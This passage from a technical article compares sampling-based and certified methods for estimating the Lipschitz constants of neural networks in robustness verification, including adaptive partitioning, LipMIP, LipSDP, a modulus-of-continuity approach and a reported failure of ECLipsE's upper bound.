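| Hidden layers | Points | Uniform | Adaptive | Time, uniform | Time, adaptive | Time, LipMIP |
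|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5,000 | −0.007% | −0.007% | 0.3 s | 1.3 s | 1.5 s |
| 8, 8 | 10,000 | −0.29% | −0.29% | 0.8 s | 2.7 s | 6.2 s |
| 20, 20 | 150,000 | −20.7% | −17.0% | 12 s | 45 s | 6.0 s |
| 8, 8, 8 | 100,000 | L ≥ 89.9 | L ≥ 89.9 | 9 s | 21 s | over 120 s |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 100,000 | L ≥ 94.1 | L ≥ 94.1 | 12 s | 25 s | over 300 s |

Adaptive sampling did better on only one of the five networks. On that network, it would reduce the overstatement of a robustness score from 26% to 21%, before any cap, but it took nearly four times as long as uniform sampling. LipMIP found the exact answer for the same network in six seconds. On the other four networks, the results of the two sampling methods agreed almost to the last published digit, probably because both methods had found the same linear piece of each network.

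For the deepest network, LipSDP gave a certified upper bound of 429.1. Nazarov and colleagues call this bound very loose, "at least 356% higher", but they compare it with their own sampled estimate of 94.1. Since L can't be below 94.1, the LipSDP bound is at most 356% too high. The results don't rule out that the bound is close to L, in which case the sampled estimate is less than half of L.

Sampling copes better with larger networks. In a test on untrained networks with 64 neurons per layer and a 60-second limit, adaptive sampling handled 11 hidden layers, LipSDP nine and LipMIP three. But sampling can finish in time more easily because it gives no guarantee about its answer.

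### Why splitting by pixel is hard for images

Partitioning evenly by cutting each of 784 pixel ranges in half produces about 10²³⁶ boxes, too many to put a point in each. Adaptive partitioning avoids this by making few cuts. If it cuts at iterations 2, 4, 8 and so on, as in the synthetic tests, 150,000 iterations allow only 17 cuts, so at least 767 of the 784 pixels keep their full range.

Even if all 17 cuts fall on the same box, its diagonal shrinks by less than 1%, although its volume falls to 1/131,072 of the original. Two points in the box can still be almost as far apart as before, so a large gradient at one is little evidence of a large gradient at the other.

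The cuts also don't line up with the network's kinks, where neurons switch on or off. A neuron usually switches according to a weighted sum of many pixels. If it depends equally on all 784, halving one pixel's range shifts the sum's average by only about 3% of the sum's standard deviation, so the neuron is on almost equally often in both halves. The algorithm would need many cuts to separate a steep region from a flat one. Cutting across the directions in which the gradient changes most might work better, but would require finding those directions first.

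If the exploration constant c is badly chosen, the algorithm may leave the steepest box unexplored for a long time. Nazarov and colleagues suggest sampling a few gradients first to roughly estimate their average and spread. They prove that the estimate approaches L as the number of samples grows, but leave the speed of convergence for future work.

### A better lower bound on L is not a certificate

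L is the largest gradient norm in the ball, so neither uniform nor adaptive sampling can find a larger one, as long as the gradients come from the real network and not BPDA approximations. Dividing the margin by the largest sampled norm therefore gives a distance at least as large as the guaranteed distance, g(x₀)/L. Better sampling brings the estimate closer to g(x₀)/L but cannot establish that the two are equal.

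The reverse Weibull fit, which is meant to correct for the remaining gap between the largest sampled gradient norm and the true maximum, can't simply be added to adaptive sampling. The fit assumes that the gradient norms are independent draws from one distribution, and they aren't when each sampled point depends on the earlier ones.

Adaptive sampling doesn't solve the staircase problem either. Every sampled gradient on the staircase is zero, so once each box has more than ten samples, all the boxes score zero and the algorithm can't use the scores to choose between them.

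### Functions with no Lipschitz constant

Another approach compares the network's outputs instead of its gradients. *Beyond Lipschitz* (Dölz, Multerer and Palma, 2026) uses the modulus of continuity ω(t), the largest difference in output between any two inputs at most t apart. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, ω(t) is at most Lt. The function √x on the interval from 0 to 1 has no Lipschitz constant because its slope is unbounded near zero, but its modulus is √t.

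A modulus can guarantee robustness in the same way as L. If the margin's modulus ω(t) is smaller than g(x₀), no change of size t can bring the margin to zero. For example, if ω(t) = √t and the margin is 0.5, all changes smaller than 0.25 are safe.

Dölz and his co-authors estimate ω from a finite set of inputs and outputs. Their discrete modulus of continuity is the largest difference in output among the sampled pairs at most t apart, so it can't exceed the true modulus. If every point in the domain is within r/2 of a sampled point, they prove that for any t of at least r,

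0 ≤ ω(t) − ω_N(t) ≤ 3ω(r),

where ω_N is the discrete modulus. This holds for every continuous function on a bounded, closed and convex domain, whether or not it is Lipschitz. For √x, about 10,000 evenly spaced points allow r = 0.0001, so the error is at most 0.03.

The theorem shows that the estimate converges, but it doesn't make an estimate from a given sample a certified bound. The error bound contains ω(r), which is part of the unknown modulus, so we would need a separate limit on how much the function can change over a distance of r. The sampled points must also cover the whole domain. Even if we could space 70,000 points (the number of images in MNIST) as well as possible in a 784-dimensional l2 ball, some places would be at least 98.6% of the ball's radius from the nearest point. Dölz and colleagues acknowledge that reliability depends on how well the data cover the domain.

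A second theorem covers measures of steepness such as the largest value of ω(t)/t^β. If ω(t) = t^α and β is smaller than α, the error shrinks as the sample becomes denser. The Lipschitz constant is the case α = β = 1, where the theorem adds nothing because its error bound never falls below about 4L and the estimate already lies between 0 and L.

The theory assumes continuity, so it does not cover functions with jumps. In practice, comparing outputs could still reveal a staircase function, because inputs on different steps give different outputs even though the gradient is zero on every step. But when the method estimates L, it uses slopes between pairs of points, as Wood and Zhang's method does, and such slopes capture little of the gradient in high dimensions. On an MNIST network, the estimate rose from 0.179 when the team compared images in groups of ten to 0.242 when it compared all 70,000.

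Slopes between real data points can still expose a faulty upper bound. Dölz and colleagues compared their estimates with those of ECLipsE, an earlier method by Xu and Sivaranjani that is supposed to overestimate L. On four of nine networks trained on Californian house prices, the ECLipsE value was lower than a slope measured between two data points. For one network, the ECLipsE value was 4.10 and the measured slope was 5.22. If both calculations used the same scale, 4.10 can't be an upper bound on L.
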